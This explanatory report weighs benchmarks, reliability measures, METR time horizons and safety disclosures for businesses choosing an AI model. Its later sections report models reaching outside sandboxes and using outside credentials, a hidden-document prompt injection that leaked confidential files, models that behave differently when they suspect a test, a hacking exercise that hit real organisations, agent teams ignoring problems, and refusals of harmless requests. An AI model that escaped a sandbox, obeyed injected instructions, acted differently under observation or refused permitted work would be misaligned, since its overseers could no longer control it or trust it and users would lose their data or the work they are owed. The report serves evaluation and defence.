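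The same sentence can score differently on the two tests. If a model adds a true fact from memory to a summary, Vectara's method should count it as a hallucination because the fact isn't in the article. If the article is wrong, a faithful summary repeats the error and passes. Vectara's rule is usually the right one for the retailer, because a refund period that is common in the industry but isn't in the shop's policy would still be a wrong answer.

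*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), from Google, measures these abilities separately in four parts, covering supplied documents, images, memory and search. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first overall with 68.8%. It scored 69.0% on supplied documents but only 46.1% on images. A buyer whose agent reads photographs of damaged goods would learn little from the overall score.

### Tolerance for errors

L can differ greatly between two products that use the same model. Suppose a good suggestion from a brainstorming tool saves a user ten minutes and a bad one takes a minute to dismiss. L is then 0.1, and the tool should offer any idea with more than about a 9% chance of being useful. If a right answer saves a lawyer ten minutes and a wrong one takes half an hour to find and replace, L is 3. It could be far higher if a false citation reaches a court.

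Applying these two values to the launch results gives the following scores per 100 questions.

| Model | Brainstorming, L = 0.1 | Legal research, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 35 | −78 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 34 | −109 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 33 | −58 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 14 | −50 |

Grok 4 is best for brainstorming, with GPT-5 and Opus close behind and Haiku far behind. Haiku has the highest score for legal research, but all four models score worse than the 0 that a model would get by always abstaining, so none is worth using from memory for that work. No single ranking could have served both buyers, and the Omniscience Index suits only buyers whose L is close to 1.

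Newer models have made unaided answers useful to more cautious buyers. At L = 3, Fable 5.2's December results would give it a score of 43, and its score would stay positive until L reached about 6.6. But these calculations hold each model's abstention rate fixed. A model whose prompt states the penalty for an error might abstain more, as Kalai and colleagues intend, so the lawyer should include that penalty in the prompt and test the model again.

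One legal benchmark already has a much stricter rule. Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, worked with Artificial Analysis on a test of 120 private tasks in 24 areas of legal practice. Three judges mark each submission and check it against the source documents. According to Artificial Analysis, work that meets every other requirement but contains a material hallucination gets no credit. An agent that is unsure of a citation is therefore better off leaving it out. But an agent that submits nothing also gets no credit, so the rule doesn't discourage agents from attempting tasks they can't do.

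### Whether search makes memory tests obsolete

Many products now let the model search the web or a company's files, so a test that forbids this is partly out of date. The retailer's agent, for example, has no reason to remember the heating value of coke. A model with a poor memory could be an excellent support agent if it looks things up and reports them faithfully.

Jackson and colleagues reply that a model needs some knowledge to search well. If it doesn't recognise an acronym in a question, it may search for the wrong thing. A model with more knowledge can also skip some searches, which saves time and money. They suggest that models such as Haiku, which have less knowledge but recognise their limits, may suit products with search because they can tell when to look something up.

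Search also doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds no clear answer, a model scored on accuracy still does better by guessing than by abstaining. Even when the search succeeds, a model can misread the page it found.

Even with a search tool, Gemini 3 Pro failed to give a correct answer about one time in six in Google's results, scoring 83.8% on the search part of FACTS. Google DeepMind also reported that, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the error rate fell by 55% on the search questions and by 35% on the memory questions. The two parts use different questions, so these figures don't show how much search helps on a given question.

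They also don't show whether a model that abstains sensibly on AA-Omniscience will do so with a search tool. A model's caution seems to vary between tests. GPT-5 guessed often on AA-Omniscience, but The Decoder noted that it was sometimes more cautious than its competitors on Google's tests. To find out, researchers would need to give many models the same questions with and without search, and count wrong answers and abstentions each time.

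The retailer can run a small version of this test itself. It could give its policies and order records to each shortlisted model, then ask some questions that these documents answer and some that they don't. When the documents don't contain the answer, the model should always pass the customer to a member of staff, so every confident answer to those questions counts as a hallucination.

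## Reliability over repeated runs and long sessions

The retailer should ask each of those questions several times. A model's output can change from one run to the next, so it may correctly hand over one customer, then invent a refund rule when the next customer asks the same thing. Benchmarks usually report an average success rate, which can be the same for a model that fails occasionally on every kind of task and one that always fails on a few kinds.

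### Average success and repeated success

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k, the chance of success in all of k attempts, with *τ-bench*, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop and an airline. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate is

pass^k = average over all tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If six of eight runs succeed, for example, pass^2 for that task is 15/28, or 54%. GPT-4o, one of the best models in 2024, solved fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the shop's tasks was below 25%.

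The table compares two imaginary models with the same average success rate. Model E has a 90% chance of success on every task. Model F always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails the other 10%.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| pass^2 | 81% | 90% |
| pass^4 | 66% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight attempts | Almost 100% | 90% |

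In 1,000 conversations, each model would fail about 100 times, so the average is enough to predict the number of complaints. But F always fails on the same kinds of request, which the retailer can find in a trial and send straight to staff. E could fail on any request, so the retailer would have to check every conversation or accept the errors.

E is the better choice when checking is easy and failures do no harm, because a second or third attempt will usually succeed. A programmer with a good set of tests is in this position, since the tests come close to the perfect judge that Fowler and colleagues assumed.

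Real models seem to fall between E and F. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, gives an example. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its average would be 50% and its pass^6 about 34%. A model with a 50% chance on every task would have a pass^6 of less than 2%.

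### Errors over many steps

Reliability also matters within a single task. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and one mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing n steps is p^n. At 99% per step, it completes 10 steps 90% of the time but 100 steps only 37% of the time. To complete 100 steps 99% of the time, it would have to average no more than about one error in 10,000 steps.

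This calculation explains why many teams in the Berkeley study stopped their agents for approval after ten steps or fewer. Mistakes don't accumulate if a person catches them at each stop.

An agent that corrects its own mistakes can also complete much longer tasks than p^n implies. For example, it might make an error on 1% of steps but notice and repair a fixed share of those errors.

| Share of errors repaired | Chance of completing 100 steps |
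|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |

Recovery depends on the agent detecting that something is wrong. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested models from late 2025 on 150 tasks at a simulated online computer parts shop, a setting much like the retailer's. One customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database spelled as one word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models searched for the brand, found nothing and told the customer that the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as a possible error and searched by product name instead.

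Other errors produce no such warning. Asked to find orders from August 2025, Kimi K2 Turbo searched August 2024 and presented the results as being from 2025. A search of the wrong year still returns an ordinary list of orders, so neither the agent nor the customer has an obvious reason to check it.

The best model in the study, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks. Ritchie and colleagues work at Surge AI, which built the simulated shop, and the models are now a year old, so the examples are more useful than the failure rate. Only the stronger models adapted after a failed search, so newer agents probably complete many more steps than you would expect from their error rate per step.

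Errors can also make later errors more likely, in which case p^n overestimates the success rate. For example, an agent that misreads a customer's order number at the start may carry out the next 20 steps correctly but on the wrong order.

### Gains in reliability and gains in accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models have become more reliable as they have become more capable. The Princeton researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that browse the web and handle files, and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which earlier research had found mistakes.

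Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, changed the format of the data and asked the agents how confident they were. Drawing on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, they divided reliability into four parts.

| Part | What the researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar steps and similar costs | Low outcome consistency in all models |
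| Robustness | Whether success survives rewording, tool failures and new data formats | Good for failures and formats, but very uneven for rewording |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's confidence matches its results | Better overall, but no better at separating successes from failures on GAIA |
| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how seriously | Fewer violations in the newest models; wrong charges and refunds most common |

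The overall reliability score averages the first three parts. It rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy improved much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Models from the three companies had similar scores, so a buyer couldn't get much better reliability by switching between them.

The result needs careful reading, because Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be separate from accuracy. They calculate the consistency of outcomes as

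C = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that succeeds half the time scores 0, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Model E would therefore score 0.64 and Model F would score 1. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1.

Buyers can gain a lot from better models even when the reliability score grows slowly. Suppose a model always solves the same 40% of tasks and always fails the rest, while its successor always solves 80% and always fails the other 20%. The buyer's pass^k doubles, but consistency doesn't change. Slow growth in the reliability score means that newer models still give mixed results on many tasks, so their pass^k is well below their average success rate.

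Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. Ranking the models by consistency therefore reverses their order by capability, as the ranking test requires, but some of the small models' consistency may come from failing the same tasks every time. To know whether the reversal matters, a buyer would need each model's pass^k, the probability that it succeeds in all k runs of a task.

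Agents also used very different amounts of computing between runs of the same task, especially on GAIA. Occasional runs can therefore cost several times the average for a task. Anyone who sets a spending limit per task needs to know the range as well as the average, because an agent that hits the limit has spent the full amount without finishing the task.

The researchers used only one agent program for each benchmark, relied on a language model to judge safety, and included only 26 airline tasks. But the design would work well for a buyer's own trial, since running 100 old conversations five times each costs no more than running 500 once. Running 500 different conversations would give a better estimate of the average, but the repeats would show which requests the agent handles the same way every time.

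### Conversations that reveal a request in parts

Customers rarely put everything a support agent needs into their first message. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. They took tasks such as coding, database queries and maths problems from existing benchmarks, split each instruction into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn.

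Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance fell by an average of 39% when an instruction was split over several turns instead of given in full at once. When a single message contained all the reworded pieces, the models did almost as well as with the original instruction. The loss therefore came mainly from the splitting, not the rewording.

Laban and colleagues ran the same conversations repeatedly and separated the loss into a decline in ability and a decline in reliability. Ability, measured by a model's 90th-percentile score, fell by only about 15%. Reliability fell much more, and the gap between a model's 90th- and 10th-percentile scores more than doubled. The models tended to guess at missing details, answer too early and then build on their first answer even after the user had given them information that contradicted it.

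In this case, one error makes others more likely. The result is also consistent with the medical example of Raman and colleagues, in which scores fell once the conversation took several turns.

The 39% figure comes from models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are trained for much longer tasks. The simulated users also never corrected a model's wrong assumption, as a real customer might. A retailer can repeat the test cheaply by giving each model the same past cases twice, once as a full summary and once message by message. If a model scores much lower message by message, the retailer could have the agent ask for the order number and the reason for the return before it does anything else.

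### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how models cope with longer tasks. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete each task and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human expert needs for a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success. Both horizons measure task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

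In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 1 hour 3 minutes. A buyer who can accept no more than one failure in five should therefore consider it for tasks of about an hour.

Many businesses would want 99% reliability. Extending the curve from the published 50% and 80% horizons would put Opus 4.6's 99% horizon at about nine seconds, but that implausible figure mainly shows how unreliable the curve becomes so far from the measured range. METR does not publish 99% horizons, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and could be distorted by a few broken ones. It expects horizons at higher reliability levels to grow at a similar rate, as the 50% and 80% horizons have.

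The tasks are no longer hard enough to measure newer models reliably. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or longer. In May 2026, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Small choices in the analysis also affect the results more near this limit. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

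The 80% horizon stays within the range of the tasks for longer. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026), citing Ethan Mollick of Wharton, reports an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos. Expert forecasters had not expected models to reach three to four hours until the end of the year.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. Faisal doesn't give the success rate behind the figure, but METR's headline results normally use a 50% success rate.

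Progress was less impressive on tasks that need judgement. METR had models design new tests for AI systems, but its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Outside analysts have found that the trend is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would more than double or halve the horizons. Forecasters care most about the trend, but a buyer who wants to know whether a model can do a four-hour job needs the horizon itself.

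Equal ratios between horizons don't represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks with results from 26 models and found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

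The limits METR places on the use of its figures matter most to buyers. METR uses self-contained tasks that a program can score. Its human testers were as new to the work as a freelancer on the first day, and an employee who knows the company's systems might need far less time. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can take over an employee's working day, and it is very weak evidence of how well the model would handle customer support.

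### Three faults in Anthropic's service

Even a thorough trial covers only the days the buyer runs it. In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude had become worse. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic blamed three overlapping infrastructure faults and denied that it ever lowered quality because of high demand.

- From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A change on 29 August made the problem worse, and it reached 16% in the worst hour.
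- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally made models produce the wrong words, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer.
- A change to the way the servers chose each word exposed a hidden bug in other software, which sometimes made them discard the most likely word.

The first fault affected users unevenly, which an average would hide. Once the system had sent a user's request to the wrong kind of server, it tended to send later ones there too. A small share of misrouted requests could therefore ruin whole sessions for some users while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

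Anthropic said its evaluations had not captured the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A model that writes a faulty line of code and then fixes it still passes a benchmark, even though a user would see the mistake and have to wait for the fix. The evaluations were also noisy, the faults caused different symptoms on different hardware, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about.

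Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. The 2026 complaints about Claude Code had different causes, but internal tests again missed most of the problem. A company that depends on a model should therefore repeat a small set of its own tests every day or week, even if neither the model nor the company's software has changed. It would need several hundred runs to notice a fall in the success rate from 90% to 85%, because with 100 runs chance alone moves the result by about three points in either direction.

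### OpenAI's success rates from its own research

OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports how often agents succeed at tasks the company's own researchers give them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. The success rate generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the latest six months had needed at least one human intervention.

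The November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), reports tasks that agents finished without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These success rates come from real use, which laboratories rarely report to buyers, and they vary greatly by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. A manager who relied on an average would trust agents too little with monitoring and far too much with writing that code.

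OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they give to agents, so the rise since March does not measure capability alone. Suppose agents did only the two kinds of work above, and always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of the others. If monitoring grew from 39% to 60% of the tasks, the average success rate would rise from 46% to 57% even though the agents were no better. Learning which tasks to delegate benefits OpenAI, but another company wouldn't get that benefit just by buying the same model.

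Buyers can't compare these figures with Anthropic's. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. Anthropic's figure is a share of all that work, weighted by the time people would need to do it and based partly on Claude's own ratings, whereas OpenAI's is a success rate on tasks researchers chose to delegate.

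OpenAI's rates are much lower than METR's horizons would suggest. Fitting a curve like METR's to the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. This estimate is rough because it uses only two points, but METR's tests put the 50% horizon of the best models at around a working week.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) found a similar gap with more data. Naam used scores on a capability index to estimate METR-style horizons for newer models. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house horizon for the same models. The estimate for the best model available at the start of September was 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes inside OpenAI. Naam got similar results with figures from Google.

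The comparison exaggerates the difference in some ways. Naam's benchmark horizons are extrapolations, which METR considers unreliable at such lengths. OpenAI's unaided rate excludes tasks that an agent completed after a single hint, and some of the researchers' requests may have been impossible. But METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic test of success, and much of a researcher's work has neither. Most companies' work is probably closer to the researchers' in this respect, so OpenAI's in-house figures are the safer starting point for deciding how long a task to leave to an agent.

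## Safety reports and the safety questions of deployers

An agent that works for hours without supervision can cause harm as well as fail at its task. Suppose the retailer's support agent can read customers' records and issue refunds. It might obey instructions that an outsider has hidden in a message or web page, delete or leak data, or use access that nobody gave it. It might also refuse legitimate work because a request looks dangerous.

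Anthropic has found that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at getting around restrictions, sometimes in ways nobody thought to forbid. So the retailer can't assume that the model with the highest benchmark scores is the safest, and has to look in the system cards for answers to its safety questions.

### What system cards test

Much of a frontier system card is about larger dangers, such as the model helping someone build a weapon or attack computer systems. In the 5.1 card, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

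Mowshowitz quotes an account of a safety test in which participants used Mythos 5.2 and had 16 hours for a task on rare earths or on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the submissions would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for submissions made with Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic does not make clear what result would have crossed its threshold for stricter safeguards.

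In the 5.1 card, the chapters on catastrophic risks and cybersecurity take up 45 pages and the alignment chapter 49. Hidden instructions get about nine pages, and the results on refusing harmless single requests get less than one.

### Answers for three Claude models

Anthropic released three of its strongest models between September and November 2026. The table shows what it reported about three of the retailer's questions.

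| Question | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Mythos 5.2 | Are the figures comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it obey hidden instructions? | Separate results for coding, computer use and browsing | Similar to or better than Opus 5 on every test reported | A separate section of results | Only where the models took the same test |
| Does it exceed its permissions? | Workarounds in under 0.01% of monitored completions | Used outside resources in 3.3% of sandbox scenarios | Used outside resources in 3.1% of sandbox scenarios | Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 only |
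| Does it refuse legitimate work? | Rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics | Rarely refused harmless requests | About 55% fewer blocked requests for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1 | No, because blocks come from separate screening software |

The figures on permissions depend heavily on the denominator. The 0.01% for Mythos 5.1 comes from monitoring Anthropic's own everyday use of the model and is a share of completions, or single responses. An agent may produce 200 completions in one session. At a rate of 0.01% per completion, if errors are independent, it would work around a restriction in about 2% of sessions. The 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 comes from scenarios that Anthropic designed to provoke such behavior. Neither figure estimates how often the retailer's agent would misbehave.

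Deleted and leaked data are harder to look up because the 5.1 card's table of contents has no heading for either. Results on hidden instructions partly cover leaks, since an outsider can use such instructions to steal data. VentureBeat describes an attack by the security firm PromptArmor on Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. PromptArmor hid instructions in a document inside a folder of confidential files. Claude then sent private data out through Anthropic's API, which the agent's security settings allowed. The attack worked on a small Haiku model and on Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, so paying for the better model would not have protected the user.

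The number of attempts matters too. If a hidden instruction succeeds with probability q each time, and attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − q)^k

An attack that works 0.1% of the time has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000. A shop that reads thousands of messages a week should therefore ask how many attempts the attacker was allowed when a published success rate was measured.

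Comparing Claude with another company's model requires running the same test on both under the same conditions. The Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, an external test on which Mythos 5.1 was the most robust model Anthropic had released, could serve this purpose. Until other laboratories report results on it, the retailer will have to run its own attacks on each shortlisted model, for instance by hiding instructions in some of its old conversations.

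### A weakened sandbox and three different rates

The most useful safety number for a buyer measures how often a model reaches outside its sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. In tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

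*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests whether a model will leave its sandbox. The model gets a routine task that something outside the sandbox would help it finish. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), adds that Siren has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The instructions may stress urgency, but they never tell the model to leave the sandbox or permit it to use anything outside. A second, secure sandbox surrounds the first to protect real systems.

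Siren separates three kinds of behaviour, and the rates differ greatly:

- The newest Claude models reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios.
- They used what they found without a reasonable justification in 0.6% to 1.6%.
- The 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 appears to count all use of outside resources, justified or not.

If all three figures come from the same test, Mythos 5.2 used something outside the sandbox in only about one in seven to one in ten of the scenarios where it tried to leave. The first rate is the relevant one for a retailer that considers any such attempt a breach, while the second or third is more relevant to a retailer worried about stolen credentials.

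The drop from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 is a good reason to prefer Mythos 5.2 for work with sensitive access. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, which had a rate of 3.3%, is too small to matter. With about 1,700 scenarios, it could easily be due to chance.

Buyers can also reduce the risk without changing models. Anthropic told the model what kind of sandbox it was in, what it could access, and when to stop and report a problem. These instructions cut attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%. Anthropic then added a tool for reporting security holes and an automatic check of commands before they run. With all three measures, unjustified use fell from 25.8% to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the five other models. The older model with these protections therefore did better than the newest ones without them. Anthropic warns that these rates do not carry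 over directly to real use, and that companies still need to repair the sandbox.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that suspects it is in a test may behave better than it would with real customers, so the 3.1% could be too low. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. 新智元's *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also suspected a test in 41.1% of samples in an audit by the evaluator Apollo Research, up from 27.7% for its predecessor.

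cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines what the 5.2 card reveals about this. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases in which the model treated a situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema argues that the card gives almost no indication of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

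Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 cybersecurity tests and found three in which Claude had reached the real internet and entered the systems of three organisations. Claude had assumed that everything it first encountered was part of a simulation. This false belief probably made the harm more likely.

A retailer can make its own tests harder for a model to recognize. The Chinese evaluator 方寸跃迁 found signs that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suspected it was being tested in 77% to 95% of runs when it faced an obvious safety dilemma, but in 25% to 67% when the same kind of test looked like ordinary engineering or research. A retailer could mix a few traps into old refund requests, which should look more like normal work than a purpose-built safety test.

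Laboratory tests can also produce real incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off the safeguards that ordinary Fable customers have. The rate is little help in predicting how a support agent will behave, but a company that uses agents to test its own network should take it seriously.

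### Refusals of legitimate work

Safeguards can also stop a model from doing useful work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) said that Fable's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. When they triggered, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. That 5% includes requests Anthropic meant to catch, so the rate of mistaken triggers was lower.

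The average is a poor guide for any one buyer. A shop that sells phone cases will rarely mention viruses or software exploits, but a biology laboratory may mention viruses in every session. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked biological questions "sometimes comically" broad. He wrote that buyers might also avoid Fable 5 because customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

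From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity, 40% in biology and 55% overall. If these two categories cover all blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. A buyer would still need to know what share of its own legitimate requests Fable blocks, which it can measure in a trial.

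Refusals by the model itself involve a trade-off. In cybersecurity coding tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. By contrast, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but refused malicious requests least often. A security company might welcome that result while a company with a public chatbot might not, so a single safety score would mislead at least one of them.

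### Teams of agents

System cards mostly assess one model at a time, but many companies now divide work among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) compares single agents with cooperative teams of individually safety-trained agents. On software and consulting tasks, teams acted less safely than a single agent. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because others might act. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

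Adding a second checker can make a system worse if the checkers rely on each other. Suppose one agent working alone catches 90% of improper refunds. If each of two agents catches only 60% because it relies on the other, together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%, even if their mistakes are independent.

Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead or having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team did. Both are easy for the retailer to try. The study covers only two kinds of work, so the size of the effect in customer support is unknown, but it gives buyers good reason to test the whole team. The 5.1 card's tests of how well several agents work together are in the capabilities chapter rather than the safety chapters.

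### Outside audits of disclosure

The independent study *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 release reports from developers and 183 evaluations from other sources for information on subjects such as bias, privacy, environmental impact and labour practices. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and in some areas it had declined. Outside evaluators covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but they could not supply facts that only the developer has, such as where the training data came from.

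Reuel and colleagues also interviewed developers, who often gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped sell the product or regulation required them. If large customers required data leak rates before buying a model, laboratories would probably start to publish them.

The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual academic assessment of how much developers disclose, also fell, from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 edition changed some of the questions and added companies, so the fall doesn't mean that every developer became more secretive. A high score shows that a company discloses a lot, not that its models are safe.

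### Whether buyers select on safety

Security ranked high among the barriers in the DataRobot and LangChain surveys, but neither covered how buyers choose a model. Companies' practices suggest that they mostly manage the risk themselves. Teams in the Berkeley study limited their agents to a few steps or to reading data, and the Siren results suggest that such precautions can matter more than the choice of model. The American companies in the House report adopted Chinese open-weight models that lawmakers consider a security risk. Buyers of open-weight models may also have less information, because these models often lack the long system cards of closed models, according to 新智元.

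Most buyers probably treat safety as a minimum requirement. A bank may reject a model that fails its security review, then choose among the rest by quality and cost. But buyers notice refusals and data rules that get in the way of their work, so laboratories have a commercial reason to reduce refusals of harmless requests.

### Tests for the public and tests for the buyer

Laboratories have good reason to concentrate on catastrophic risks in their system cards. If a criminal used a model to make a weapon, most of the victims would be people who had never bought access to it. A retailer gains almost nothing from choosing a model that refuses to help the criminal, so customers would not demand tests for these risks even if society badly needed them. The public and regulators need the results. The 5.1 card refers to legal obligations under California's AI transparency law and the EU's AI Act,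 and the EU has been able to enforce its rules on these models since August 2026.

Also, only laboratories can run some of these tests, because they can recruit experts in dangerous fields and examine a version of the model without safety training. The retailer, however, knows which tools its agent has and what a leaked record would cost.

This defence works well for weapons and less well for hidden instructions and exceeded permissions. When a shop's support agent leaks data, it harms the shop's customers, who did not choose the model either. A small shop may also lack the skill to test its agent with realistic attacks, while a laboratory already has the staff and the tests. Anthropic publishes results of this kind alongside its tests for catastrophic risks, so a laboratory can serve buyers as well as the public.

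### Kimi K3.1 Pro's lower hacking score

Protecting the public can also lower a score that a laboratory would like to advertise. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

Moonshot had fewer options than Anthropic, which can screen requests to Fable because they pass through its own service or a partner's. Anyone can run Kimi on their own computers without such screening. Removing the material weakens the ability itself for every user, including companies that test their own defences, although someone with enough data and computing power could try to restore it through further training.

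Anthropic's Fable 5.2 table uses Mythos scores for two cybersecurity tests, so it does not show how much Fable's safeguards lower its performance on them. Moonshot's choice, by contrast, directly lowers the score it can report. The lower score may not have mattered much commercially, because the Artificial Analysis Index includes no hacking tests.

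## What developers train for: GPT-4o's flattery and the incentives since

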